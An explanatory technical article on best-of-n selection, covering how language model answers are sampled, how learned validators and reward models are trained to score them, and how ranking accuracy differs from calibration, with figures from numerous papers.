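# Choosing among language model outputs by a learned validator's confidence

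## Sampling several answers and letting a second model choose

Best-of-n selection is a way to improve a language model's answers without retraining the model. The model answers the same question n times, a second model scores each answer, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Researchers consider it a form of test-time scaling, which means spending extra computation when a model answers a question rather than when it trains. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) divides test-time scaling into sequential forms, where a model keeps reasoning about or revising one answer, and parallel forms, where it produces several answers and a rule picks one. Best-of-n is the simplest parallel form.

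The procedure predates large language models. In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) trace it to 2005 work on parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. A parser listed its most likely analyses, and a separate scoring function picked one. The scoring function is now usually a language model too. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, for example, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one to grade answers to school math problems.

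### Why one prompt gives many answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts those numbers into probabilities. A decoding method then uses the probabilities to pick a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, so the same prompt yields the same text each time, and repeated runs produce no new answers. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so each run can produce a different answer.

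A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives the usual formula. If $z(t)$ is the model's raw number for token $t$, and $T$ is the temperature, then

$$P_T(t) = \frac{\exp(z(t)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z(j)/T)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 moves them to about 94% and 6%. Raising it to 2 moves them to 67% and 33%. As *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, temperature does not change what the model knows. It changes how widely the draws range over possibilities the model already contains.

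A long solution involves hundreds or thousands of these draws, and an early one can determine the rest. Cobbe and colleagues observed that when a solution by one of their 2021 models went wrong, it quickly became unrecoverable. Newer reasoning models catch some of their mistakes midway, but repeated runs on a hard problem still reach different answers.

Sampling gives the validator different answers to choose from, but it can lower their average accuracy. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' collection of grade-school math problems. Before any further training, the model got 42.3% of a set of held-out problems right with greedy decoding and 21.4% with sampling at a temperature of 1. When sampling lowers accuracy in this way, selection has to make up the loss before it can improve on greedy decoding.

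### The procedure

However many answers a model produces, the user normally sees one. A system "is graded on the one answer it submits," as Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, puts it. Best-of-n gets from many answers to one in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The *generator*, the language model that writes the answers, produces n complete outputs for the prompt. Each output is a *candidate*.
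2. **Score.** The *validator*, the model that judges the answers, reads the prompt together with one candidate and produces a number, the confidence score. It does this for all n.
3. **Rank.** The system sorts the candidates by score.
4. **Return.** The system hands over the candidate at the top and discards the others.

Given a prompt $x$, candidates $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and a validator $v$, the system returns the $y_i$ with the largest $v(x, y_i)$. Cobbe and colleagues used $n = 100$ in most of their tests.

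The generator's compute grows in proportion to n, and the validator's scoring adds more. Welleck and colleagues note that the method works even when the generator is available only through a company's interface, with no access to its weights or probabilities. The same network can serve as both generator and validator. Cobbe and colleagues trained two separate networks to keep the generator from overfitting, while Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, had a single model write the candidates and then judge them.

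In step 4, best-of-n ignores how far the highest score is above the second-highest. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* examines the scores that one language model gave to 180 attempts at 36 command-line tasks, with five attempts per task. Every task had both successful and failed attempts. On half of the tasks, the top two scores differed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The literature has no settled name for the second model. "Verifier" is common in work on mathematics and code, where answers are right or wrong. "Reward model" comes from reinforcement learning, where the same kind of score serves as a training signal. "Judge" usually means a general-purpose language model prompted to grade answers. These terms overlap heavily. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, write that verifiers "serve as reward models," and *LLM-as-a-Verifier*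 (2026) lists learned verifiers as one kind of reward model. "Validator" here covers all three.

The score approximates *true quality*, meaning what the user actually wants. For a math problem, true quality may simply be correctness. For an essay it is vaguer, and experimenters often measure it with a larger model whose verdict they treat as the truth. As Welleck and colleagues describe it, a reward function approximates the user's notion of an acceptable answer, and a learned validator approximates the reward function. The mathematics validator of Cobbe and colleagues shows both approximations. A teacher wants sound reasoning that leads to the right result, but the training labels recorded only whether the final number was right, so a solution that reached it by flawed reasoning counted as correct. The validator then learned to predict those labels imperfectly.

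### What sampling buys, and what it leaves undone

Drawing more candidates raises *coverage*, the probability that at least one of the n candidates is correct. Papers also call it pass@n. Suppose a generator has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Ten attempts all fail with probability $0.7^{10}$, or about 2.8%, so coverage at n = 10 is

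$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%.$$

If the system returns one of the ten candidates at random, the user gets a correct answer 30% of the time, because on average three of the ten are correct. This is the same rate as with a single attempt, and drawing more candidates does not change it.

A perfect validator would raise the success rate from 30% to 97%. It could go no higher because, as Tomihari and Ichikawa stress, a method that only ranks a fixed pool can never beat the pool's coverage. A bad validator can do worse than choosing at random. One that ranked every wrong answer above every right one would succeed only when all ten candidates were correct, about six times in a million.

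The 97% is itself too high for a whole set of questions, because questions differ in difficulty. A generator can average 30% by solving half of the questions 60% of the time and never solving the other half. Ten attempts then give a coverage of about 50%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the simple formula, applied to an average success rate, always gives an upper bound when success rates vary. Iyengar cites an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that solved problems from MATH, a harder benchmark than GSM8K, 27% of the time on average. The formula predicts 96% coverage at ten attempts, but the measured success rates gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

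A pool of candidates sometimes contains clues about which one is right. If most candidates agree on a final answer, that answer is often correct, and a system can return it without a validator, a method called majority vote. But even a large pool may contain no clue. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) prove this with a toy case in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. There are M possible answers, and all but one are acceptable. The generator picks uniformly among the M, regardless of which one is bad. The samples therefore look the same wherever the bad answer sits, and no amount of sampling helps to avoid it. The information has to come from somewhere else, such as a test, a constraint or a model that has learned something relevant.

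Hou's experiment shows how much that information helps. Hou drew 32 candidate answers for each of 512 GSM8K questions and kept them fixed while changing the checker that chose among them. The first checker was a program that compared each final answer with the answer key. Hou then either flipped some share of its verdicts at random or replaced it with a check of the answer's layout alone.

| How the system chose among the same 32 candidates | Questions answered correctly |
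|---|---|
| No selection | 20.9% |
| Exact check against the key | 77.2% |
| Exact check, 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Exact check, 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| Exact check, 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |
| Layout check only | 21.3% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |

The exact check reached the pool's coverage, as expected. When one verdict in ten was wrong, selection lost 43% of the available gain. With three in ten wrong, it did much worse than majority vote, and probably worse than one greedy answer from the same model, judging by the 42.3% that Hou measured on other questions from the benchmark. Good layout correlates weakly with correctness, but selecting by the layout check was no better than choosing at random. Random flips are a crude model of how a learned validator fails, since its mistakes tend to follow patterns.

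Sunkaraneni and colleagues report a much better result with a selector made of language models. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from open-source software. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, resolved 67.0% of the issues in one attempt, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0%. The selector used some model calls to filter out weak candidates and others to compare the remaining ones in pairs, and the patch it chose was correct for 76.4% of issues. It therefore achieved 9.4 of the 12 possible percentage points of improvement, or 78%. Best-of-n with a single score per candidate is simpler, but its selector can be judged the same way, by how much of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and coverage it closes.

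### Exact checks and learned validators

Some fields don't need a learned validator because an exact check exists. A proof checker such as Lean mechanically confirms each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and a complete test suite runs a program and compares its behavior with the specification. Where such a check is available, more coverage means more success. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled 250 attempts per issue from a weak model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, and used the software's own tests to pick out the successes. The share of issues solved on a smaller version of SWE-bench rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

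Real test suites are not complete, because they try only a finite number of inputs. Bay and Yearick class them as proxies, along with learned reward models, because a wrong program can pass every test. An answer key, like the one in Hou's experiment, is exact but rarely of practical use. Researchers can use it to measure a method on problems with known answers, but a user who already had the key would have no reason to ask the question.

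Most questions have no exact check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of creative writing, open-ended questions and complex tasks that an AI agent carries out over many steps. Several outcomes may be fine, and which is best can depend on context, taste or long-term consequences. Exact checks don't cover all of mathematics either. Lean cannot check a proof written in ordinary English, so *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) uses a language model to compare such proofs in a knockout tournament.

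When no exact check is available, a learned validator can still score any candidate, because it needs only the prompt and the candidate, not a reference answer. But Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) warn in *Soft-SVeRL* that learned validators may approve unsatisfactory responses or reject valid ones. A high score is therefore only evidence that a candidate is correct, and does not settle the matter as passing an exact check would.

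In practice, developers combine tests with a learned validator. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported scores on SWE-bench Verified of 77.2% without parallel attempts and 82.0% with them. For the higher score, the company sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded any patch that broke the tests visible in the repository, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The tests could rule out some bad patches but could not identify which of the others fixed the issue, so the scoring model made that choice.

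The quality of the decision depends on how well the validator ranks the candidates, above all at the very top of the list, where the system makes its pick. It also depends on how many candidates the system samples. Each extra candidate makes it more likely that the generator produces a correct answer, but also that the validator gives a wrong one a high score. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy began to fall beyond 400 candidates.

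## How a validator is trained

A validator learns from candidate answers, each labeled for how good it is. When questions have an answer key, nobody has to write these examples by hand, because the generator can supply the answers and a program can mark them. Cobbe and colleagues based their 2021 method on this idea. They used GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, which are long out of date, but many later methods change one part of the 2021 method and keep the rest.

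### The 2021 recipe

The starting point was the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, each with a worked solution by a human writer. The recipe has three steps:

1. **Train the generator.** Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, which means they continued its training on the GSM8K solutions. They stopped after two epochs, or passes over the data.
2. **Sample and label.** The generator wrote 100 solutions to every training problem at a temperature of 0.7, about 750,000 in all. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the key.
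3. **Train the validator.** A second network, which began as a copy of the generator, went through the labeled solutions once and learned to output the probability that a solution is correct.

The generator is trained for only two epochs because its coverage with 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then fell, although its accuracy on a single guess kept rising for much longer. A model trained repeatedly on the same problems becomes overconfident, and its solutions start to resemble one another. The validator needs varied solutions, both to learn from and to choose among.

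To let the validator output a number, Cobbe and colleagues reserved one token in the vocabulary. The network computes a raw number for that token, as it does for every other token, and a learned shift and rescaling turn it into the prediction. The other tokens keep their normal role, so the same network can still model text.

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. The usual choice for a right-or-wrong label is binary cross-entropy, which Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, write in this form:

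$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+)}\big[\log r(x,y^+)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^-)}\big[\log\big(1-r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the predicted probability that solution $y$ to problem $x$ is correct, $y^+$ is a correct solution, $y^-$ is an incorrect one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training data. A prediction of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss if the solution is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes dominate the loss. Cobbe and colleagues used mean squared error by default, which adds 0.01 and 0.81 in the same two cases. They found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

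With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a validator of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The validator therefore improved accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size, though writing 100 solutions with the small model and scoring them takes more computation per question than writing one with the large model. With small training sets, the validator did not help. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the network memorizes each problem's correct answer before it learns to recognize sound reasoning.

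### Which ingredients mattered

The same concern about memorization explains why Cobbe and colleagues had the validator make a prediction after every token (token-level) rather than once at the end of a solution (solution-level). Every token is labeled with the solution's final outcome, so an early prediction is a forecast of whether the solution will turn out right. This task is harder and noisier, and the token-level validator learned more slowly at first. It ended up better, and it was still improving when the solution-level validator had begun to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting throughout the solution pushes the network to judge the reasoning along the way.

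Much of the token-level validator's advantage seems to have come from resisting overfitting. The solution-level validator performed similarly when trained with dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly disabling parts of a network during training.

The validator also did better when it was trained to write solutions as well as grade them, rather than only to grade. Its training mixed the grading data with an equal amount of ordinary language modeling, where the network predicts the next token of a solution. Zhang and colleagues found the same benefit with newer models, though too much solution-writing data could make the grading worse.

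Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the two networks separately and found that a large generator with a small validator did much better than a small generator with a large validator. A developer can therefore save money by using a smaller validator. They also took the result as a hint that the validator "may often be relying on relatively coarse heuristics" to tell solutions apart. A small network that could not solve the problems itself was probably not checking solutions line by line.

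### What the labels miss

Labeling solutions by their final answer marks some as correct that reached it by luck, such as those in which two errors cancel out. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't estimate how common it is. It should be worse on multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess is much easier.

A validator can sometimes judge a solution better than its training labels do. In one of five hand-picked examples that Cobbe and colleagues show, the validator gave a low score to a solution with the right final answer but a faulty explanation. A teacher would agree with the low score, but the benchmark, which checks only the final answer, counts it as an error.

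Labels from incomplete test suites have a similar weakness. Later designs change what the validator learns from, and some address this weakness directly.

### Learning from pairs

A preference model learns which of two candidates is better. It still reads one candidate at a time and gives each a raw score $r$ with no fixed range. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method from statistics for analyzing paired comparisons, then converts two scores into the probability that candidate $i$ is better than candidate $j$:

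$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

The loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$. If the better candidate scores 2 points higher, the model gives it an 88% chance of being better, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it.

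This design suits tasks without an answer key, because people can often say which of two essays they prefer even when they would struggle to call either one correct. It also works for right-or-wrong questions. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) had ten language models each solve 32,000 math problems once. A program compared the final answers with the key, and the researchers discarded every problem that all ten models got right or all ten got wrong. That left about 11,400 problems, each with a group of ten solutions. Within a group, the loss compares every correct solution with every incorrect one, so four correct and six incorrect solutions give 24 pairs. A second term keeps the scores close to zero, since the pairs alone would let them drift.

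Montgomery and colleagues replaced the text output of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a small scoring network and used it to judge solutions from a model about 20 times as large. Cobbe and colleagues had also succeeded with a validator smaller than the model it judged. *Weak Discriminative Verification Enables Strong Test-time Scaling*, an earlier draft of the work by Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, compared validators of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, each combined with a rule that also counted how many candidates agreed. The two did about equally well with few candidates, but the larger one pulled ahead as the pool grew. The researchers believe that larger validators are harder to fool with persuasive wrong solutions, which become more numerous in a larger pool.

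For code, test results can supply the pairs. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Enable Scalable Code Verification by Trading Accuracy for Throughput*, trained validators on programs labeled by whether they passed every test. The validators processed programs 9.55 times as fast as the full test suites on average. The loss of accuracy varied greatly with problem difficulty. With 64 candidates on GSM8K problems solved by writing code, a 1.5-billion-parameter validator picked a correct program 86.8% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the full tests. On competitive programming problems, where checking takes the most computation, the figures were 6.4% and 20.7%. Running one test per program and breaking ties in favor of the most common program reached 15.7% on these problems.

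### Training on several rounds of the generator's attempts

Cobbe and colleagues sampled all their training solutions from one fixed generator. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, let the generator improve while they collected the data. Earlier self-training methods fine-tuned a generator on its own correct solutions and threw the incorrect ones away. V-STaR keeps both:

1. The current generator writes 16 solutions to each training problem, and an answer key or a set of tests labels them.
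2. The correct solutions join the generator's training data. All of the solutions join the validator's.
3. A new generator trains on the enlarged data and writes the next 16 solutions.

After three rounds, the validator trains on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. The loss comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for training language models on preferences:

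$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{V(y \mid x)}{G(y \mid x)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with an unusual score. The validator $V$ is a complete language model, and $V(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it would write solution $y$ given $x$. $V$ starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model $G$, and $\beta$ controls how closely it must stay to $G$. Training makes correct solutions more probable relative to incorrect ones. At selection time, the system ranks the candidates by $V(y \mid x)$ alone.

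Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models with 64 candidates per problem. It beat earlier self-training and validator methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in math and 4 to 12 in code. Spreading 48 training samples over three rounds worked better than drawing all 48 at once, because later generators make mistakes that are harder to spot. A fourth round on a programming benchmark added only 0.3%.

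V-STaR's lasting contribution is probably its data collection, because the evidence for the DPO loss is weaker. On GSM8K, a validator in the style of Cobbe and colleagues, trained on the same solutions, stopped benefiting from additional candidates after four. But Hosseini and colleagues trained both validators with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, and the original 2021 validator kept improving up to 400 candidates. Zhang and colleagues, including Hosseini, later got clearly better results from a validator that answers yes or no than from a DPO validator.

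### Grading each step

If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step six, a final-answer label marks the whole solution as wrong without locating the error. A step-level validator, or process reward model, gets a label for every step. It reads the problem and the solution up to step $t$ and outputs a score for that step. The natural loss is the cross-entropy above, applied once per step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a solution's total reward as the sum of its step scores. If the steps are $s_1, \dots, s_T$, the total is

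$$R = r(x, s_1) + r(x, s_1, s_2) + \dots + r(x, s_1, \dots, s_T).$$

Summing the step scores would favor long solutions, so selection experiments usually rank candidates by the lowest score, the product of the scores, their average or the last score.

Step labels address the flaw in final-answer labels, because a bad step gets a bad label even if the answer comes out right. Early work relied on human graders, as *GenSelect* (2025) recounts, but step labels are expensive, and more recent work gets them automatically from repeated rollouts. In a rollout, a generator completes the solution from a given step. If most attempts reach the correct answer, the step was probably sound. Because this method also depends on final answers, it keeps some of the original flaw, since a strong generator may recover from a bad step.

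*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that validators trained on final outcomes transfer more easily to new subjects. It also finds that step-level scores are noisier and easier to exploit, for example by padding a solution with wordy, useless steps.

### Writing a critique first

A generative validator writes its verdict as text, whereas the validators described so far output a number directly. In the simplest version, Zhang and colleagues append the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to a problem and a candidate solution, and fine-tune a language model to continue with the right word. The loss is the usual next-token loss, $-\log p(\text{Yes})$ for a correct solution and $-\log p(\text{No})$ for an incorrect one. The candidate's score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes".

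With this change of format alone, the validator did about as well as, or slightly better than, a scalar validator, which outputs only a number. Having the validator write a critique of the solution before answering yes or no helped more. Because a critique can contain mistakes, Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 critiques per candidate and averaged the resulting probabilities.

In one example of what a critique can catch, a word problem has two streaming services that cost $10 a month each, but the candidate solution counts $10 for both together. A scalar validator scored this solution 0.999. The critique validator recalculated the cost, found the missing $10, and gave an average score of 0.0015. Across GSM8K, a 9-billion-parameter critique validator raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.0 Pro from 73% to 93.4%. Although it was trained only on grade-school problems, it matched the scalar validator's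 32-candidate result on the harder MATH benchmark with 6.4 times fewer candidates.

A critique validator learns from example critiques, which, like solutions, can reach the right answer through poor reasoning. One common-sense method is to have a language model write critiques and keep those whose verdict matches the label. Many poor critiques pass this filter because a guess between yes and no is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues improved the quality by showing the critic a reference solution while it wrote the training examples, then removing that solution from the validator's input. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the problem is widespread and that developers should not expect good reasoning from critiques rewarded only for reaching the right verdict.

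### Working backward from the answer

Korman's *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (October 2026) trains a model to take a problem and an answer and produce the reasoning that connects them. The method judges a candidate by how well its reasoning fits its answer. The dataset needs no worked solutions, but the method does use the generator's own attempts, both right and wrong, with 32 for each problem.

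The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log q(c \mid x, a) \;+\; \lambda \max\big(m - (\ell_+ - \ell_-),\, 0\big)$$

The first part of the loss trains the inverse model $q$ to assign high probability to the reasoning $c$ from attempts that reached the correct answer $a$. This part worked badly alone because the reasoning is so much longer than the answer that the model learned to ignore the answer. The second part compares $\ell_+$, the average log-probability per token of reasoning from correct attempts, with $\ell_-$, the same average for incorrect attempts. It falls to zero once $\ell_+$ exceeds $\ell_-$ by a margin $m$, which Korman set to 1. With $\lambda$ also set to 1, a gap of 0.4 would add 0.6 to the loss.

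The inverse model scores a new candidate by computing the average log-probability per token of the candidate's reasoning, given the problem and the candidate's own answer. Scoring requires no answer key and no text generation.

Korman tested the method with a 0.6-billion-parameter generator on Countdown, a puzzle in which four given numbers must be combined into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The test used 32 candidates per puzzle and only puzzles with at least one right and one wrong candidate. Majority vote selected a wrong candidate on 24.7% of these puzzles, compared with 3.1% for the inverse model. When correct candidates were in the minority, the inverse model selected a correct one 92.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for majority vote.

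These results are striking, but Countdown is a favorable case. Choosing the candidate with the shortest reasoning, a rule that needs no training, already cut the error to 13.1%. A few lines of code can also check a Countdown answer exactly, so the task doesn't need a learned validator. On GSM8K, the inverse model chose correctly 76.5% of the time and majority vote 75.4%, a difference within the noise. Korman suggests that a Countdown answer, which is a full expression, reveals much more about the reasoning behind it than the single number that answers a GSM8K problem. The experiments also don't compare the inverse model with a conventional trained validator, so it is unclear whether the new design is better than the older ones.

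### Cost and accuracy compared

The biggest difference in compute is between validators that only read a candidate and those that write critiques of it. Montgomery and colleagues timed both on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult high-school math competition, using one graphics processor. Generating 32 candidates took 1,434 seconds. Their scalar validator scored all 32 in 1.66 seconds. A generative validator called Heimdall, writing two critiques per candidate, took 3,424 seconds, more than twice as long as generating the candidates. Part of the gap is due to Heimdall being about 20 times as large as the scalar validator.

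Scoring can take even less computation. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for phones in which the validator is a small added component that reads the base model's internal representations, so the phone does not have to run a second language model.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) provides the most direct comparison of accuracy. It trained several validator designs from the same 14-billion-parameter model and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with 16 candidates per question from each of two generators.

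| How the system chose | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 50.3% | 52.4% |
| Majority vote | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| Scalar validator, final outcome | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Scalar validator, lowest step score | 64.9% | 61.3% |
| Generative validator, final outcome | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| Generative validator, step by step | 64.3% | 62.2% |
| Coverage | 85.9% | 73.2% |

Step labels did not help here, despite their cost. Writing a critique helped, as long as the validator judged the solution as a whole. Even the best validator closed only 55% of the gap between a single attempt and coverage for Gemma, and 59% for Llama. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that generative validators hold up better on material unlike their training data.

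All of the validators in the table beat majority vote, but validators do not always do so. With 32 candidates on AIME 2025, the small scalar validator of Montgomery and colleagues reached 60.8%, while majority vote reached 66.6%. Combining the validator's scores with voting raised the result to 69.1%. For fixed time budgets of up to about 22 minutes per problem, this combination also outperformed Heimdall, because it could use the time Heimdall spent on critiques to generate more candidates. With more time, Heimdall did better.

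Some developers now accept that drawback for problems that are hard enough. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for writing proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. After a long search, it usually has no more than three finished proofs to choose from. Three versions of the Nemotron-3-Ultra language model work out which milestones a complete proof would have to reach, then grade each proof from 0 to 7, the Olympiad's scale. They do this without a reference solution. The system submits the highest-ranked proof.

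## What a confidence score measures

A validator's scores can be good in two separate ways. *Ranking accuracy* is how often a correct candidate scores higher than an incorrect one for the same prompt; random scores would give 50%. *Calibration* is how closely the scores match the fraction of candidates that are correct. For example, 80% of the candidates that a calibrated validator scores at 0.8 are correct. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a badly calibrated validator can still choose well.

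### Ranking without calibration, and the reverse

Suppose a calibrated validator scores four candidates for one prompt, and a programmer then squares every score:

| Candidate | Original score | How often candidates with this score are correct | Squared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 90% | 0.81 |
| B | 0.8 | 80% | 0.64 |
| C | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| D | 0.2 | 20% | 0.04 |

Squaring the scores keeps their order, so the system still returns candidate A. But candidates that now score 0.64 are still correct 80% of the time, so anyone who reads the new score as a probability will trust them too little. Raw scores from validators trained on pairs can't be read as probabilities either, because that training determines only the differences between scores.

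Conversely, a validator that gives every candidate a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated if 30% of the generator's answers are correct, but it is useless for choosing among them.

A validator with high ranking accuracy can still select a wrong answer. In a pool of 10 correct and 90 incorrect candidates, suppose one incorrect candidate has the highest score and the other 89 score below all the correct ones. The validator orders 98.9% of the correct–incorrect pairs correctly, but best-of-n returns a wrong answer.

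Calibration matters when a system compares a score with a fixed number or with scores from other prompts. A system might show an answer only if it is probably right, or stop sampling once a candidate reaches 0.9. With the squared scores, candidate A would fall below that threshold. A company might also send the least certain of a thousand answers to a human reviewer. A score of 0.6 then has to correspond to the same probability of being correct for easy and hard questions, which good ranking within each prompt does not ensure.

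*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a system of the first kind. It generates one answer, estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and replies "I don't know" unless the estimate exceeds a threshold. The estimate comes from a method called P(True). A prompt asks a language model whether a candidate answer is true or false, and the system takes the raw numbers the model computes for the next tokens "True" and "False". Their difference $z$ becomes a probability in two steps:

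$$z = \ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}}, \qquad \hat{p} = \sigma(\alpha z + \beta)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that turns score differences into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a separate set of questions with known answers. Without correction, a score difference of 2 would give a probability of 88%. If the model is overconfident, the fit might produce $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = -0.4$, which lowers the estimate to 65%. The correction can improve calibration, but it keeps the candidates in the same order as long as $\alpha$ is positive. Changing the generator can make the threshold wrong again.

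### Reading a grade from a prompted model

P(True) suits answers that are either right or wrong. For longer work, developers often prompt a model to grade each candidate on a scale such as 1 to 5. They usually take the grade the model writes, which discards the probabilities it gave to the other grades. Suppose the model gives one candidate a 70% probability of a 5 and a 30% probability of a 4, and gives another 55% and 45%. The most probable grade is 5 for both, so it provides no basis for choosing between them. The average grades, weighted by probability, are 4.70 and 4.55, which rank the first candidate higher.

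*LLM-as-a-Verifier*, a July 2026 paper by Jacky Kwok and colleagues, builds a validator on these averages. For candidate $y$ and prompt $x$, the expected grade on criterion $c$ in the $k$-th evaluation is

$$e_{c,k} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \phi(v_g)\, p_k(v_g \mid x, c, y)$$

The scale has $G$ levels, each with its own token $v_g$ and numerical value $\phi(v_g)$, and $p_k$ is the probability the model assigns to that token in its $k$-th evaluation. The candidate's score is the average of these expected grades over $K$ repeated evaluations and $C$ grading criteria:

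$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,\,k} e_{c,k}$$

The prompt contains two candidates side by side, and the model grades each one. The method needs no training but needs access to token probabilities.

The experiments used Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out on a computer's command line. When Gemini 2.5 Flash compared two attempts using single discrete grades, 27% of the comparisons ended in a tie. Averaging 16 evaluations reduced the ties to 5.5%, and using the expected grade eliminated them.

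Kwok and colleagues then varied each part of the formula and measured pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the successful attempt scored higher than the failed one:

| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score tokens in the calculation, from 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Evaluations per comparison, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | about 77.5% |
| Criteria, from any single one to all three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

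The three criteria were whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of error signals. Repeated evaluation averages out random variation but cannot remove a bias that every evaluation shares. The gains shrank as the number of evaluations grew.

It is less clear why a finer scale helps, since it gives the model no new information about the attempt. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* also reports the average score gap between successful and failed attempts, divided by its standard deviation. This ratio rose only from 0.775 to 0.799 as the scale became finer, which would add less than one percentage point of accuracy if the gaps followed a bell curve. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having fewer ties.

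One example suggests that the expected grade breaks ties better than chance. Two attempts had each produced a faster version of a slow database query, but only one had properly checked that the results stayed the same. Over 100 evaluations on a five-point scale, discrete grades favored the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Tossing a coin for each tie would have raised the 12 to about 56. The expected grade on the same scale favored the correct attempt 69 times, and a 20-level scale raised that to 77. However, the expected grade sometimes favored the wrong attempt, which the discrete grades never did.

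Another experiment in the same paper is less convincing. The public interfaces of some models, including GPT-5.5, do not provide token probabilities, so GPT-5.5 wrote an analysis of each pair, and Gemini 2.5 Flash read it and supplied the probabilities. Accuracy with one evaluation rose from 74.9% to 80.1%. But GPT-5.5's grades had tied in 10.9% of cases, and the accuracy measure counts a tie as a failure. Breaking those ties at random would have raised accuracy to about 80.4% without a second model.

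The full method improved final selection moderately. It used a pivot tournament, which compares every candidate with a few front-runners. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of the tasks in one attempt, and selecting among five attempts raised this to 86.5%. Coverage was 92.1%, so the method closed 38% of the gap between the single-attempt rate and coverage. On SWE-bench Verified, with one candidate from each of three models, it closed 25% of the gap.

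### The generator's own confidence

The generator computes token probabilities as it writes, so they can serve as a confidence score at almost no extra cost. The simplest version is the average log-probability of the tokens in the candidate:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

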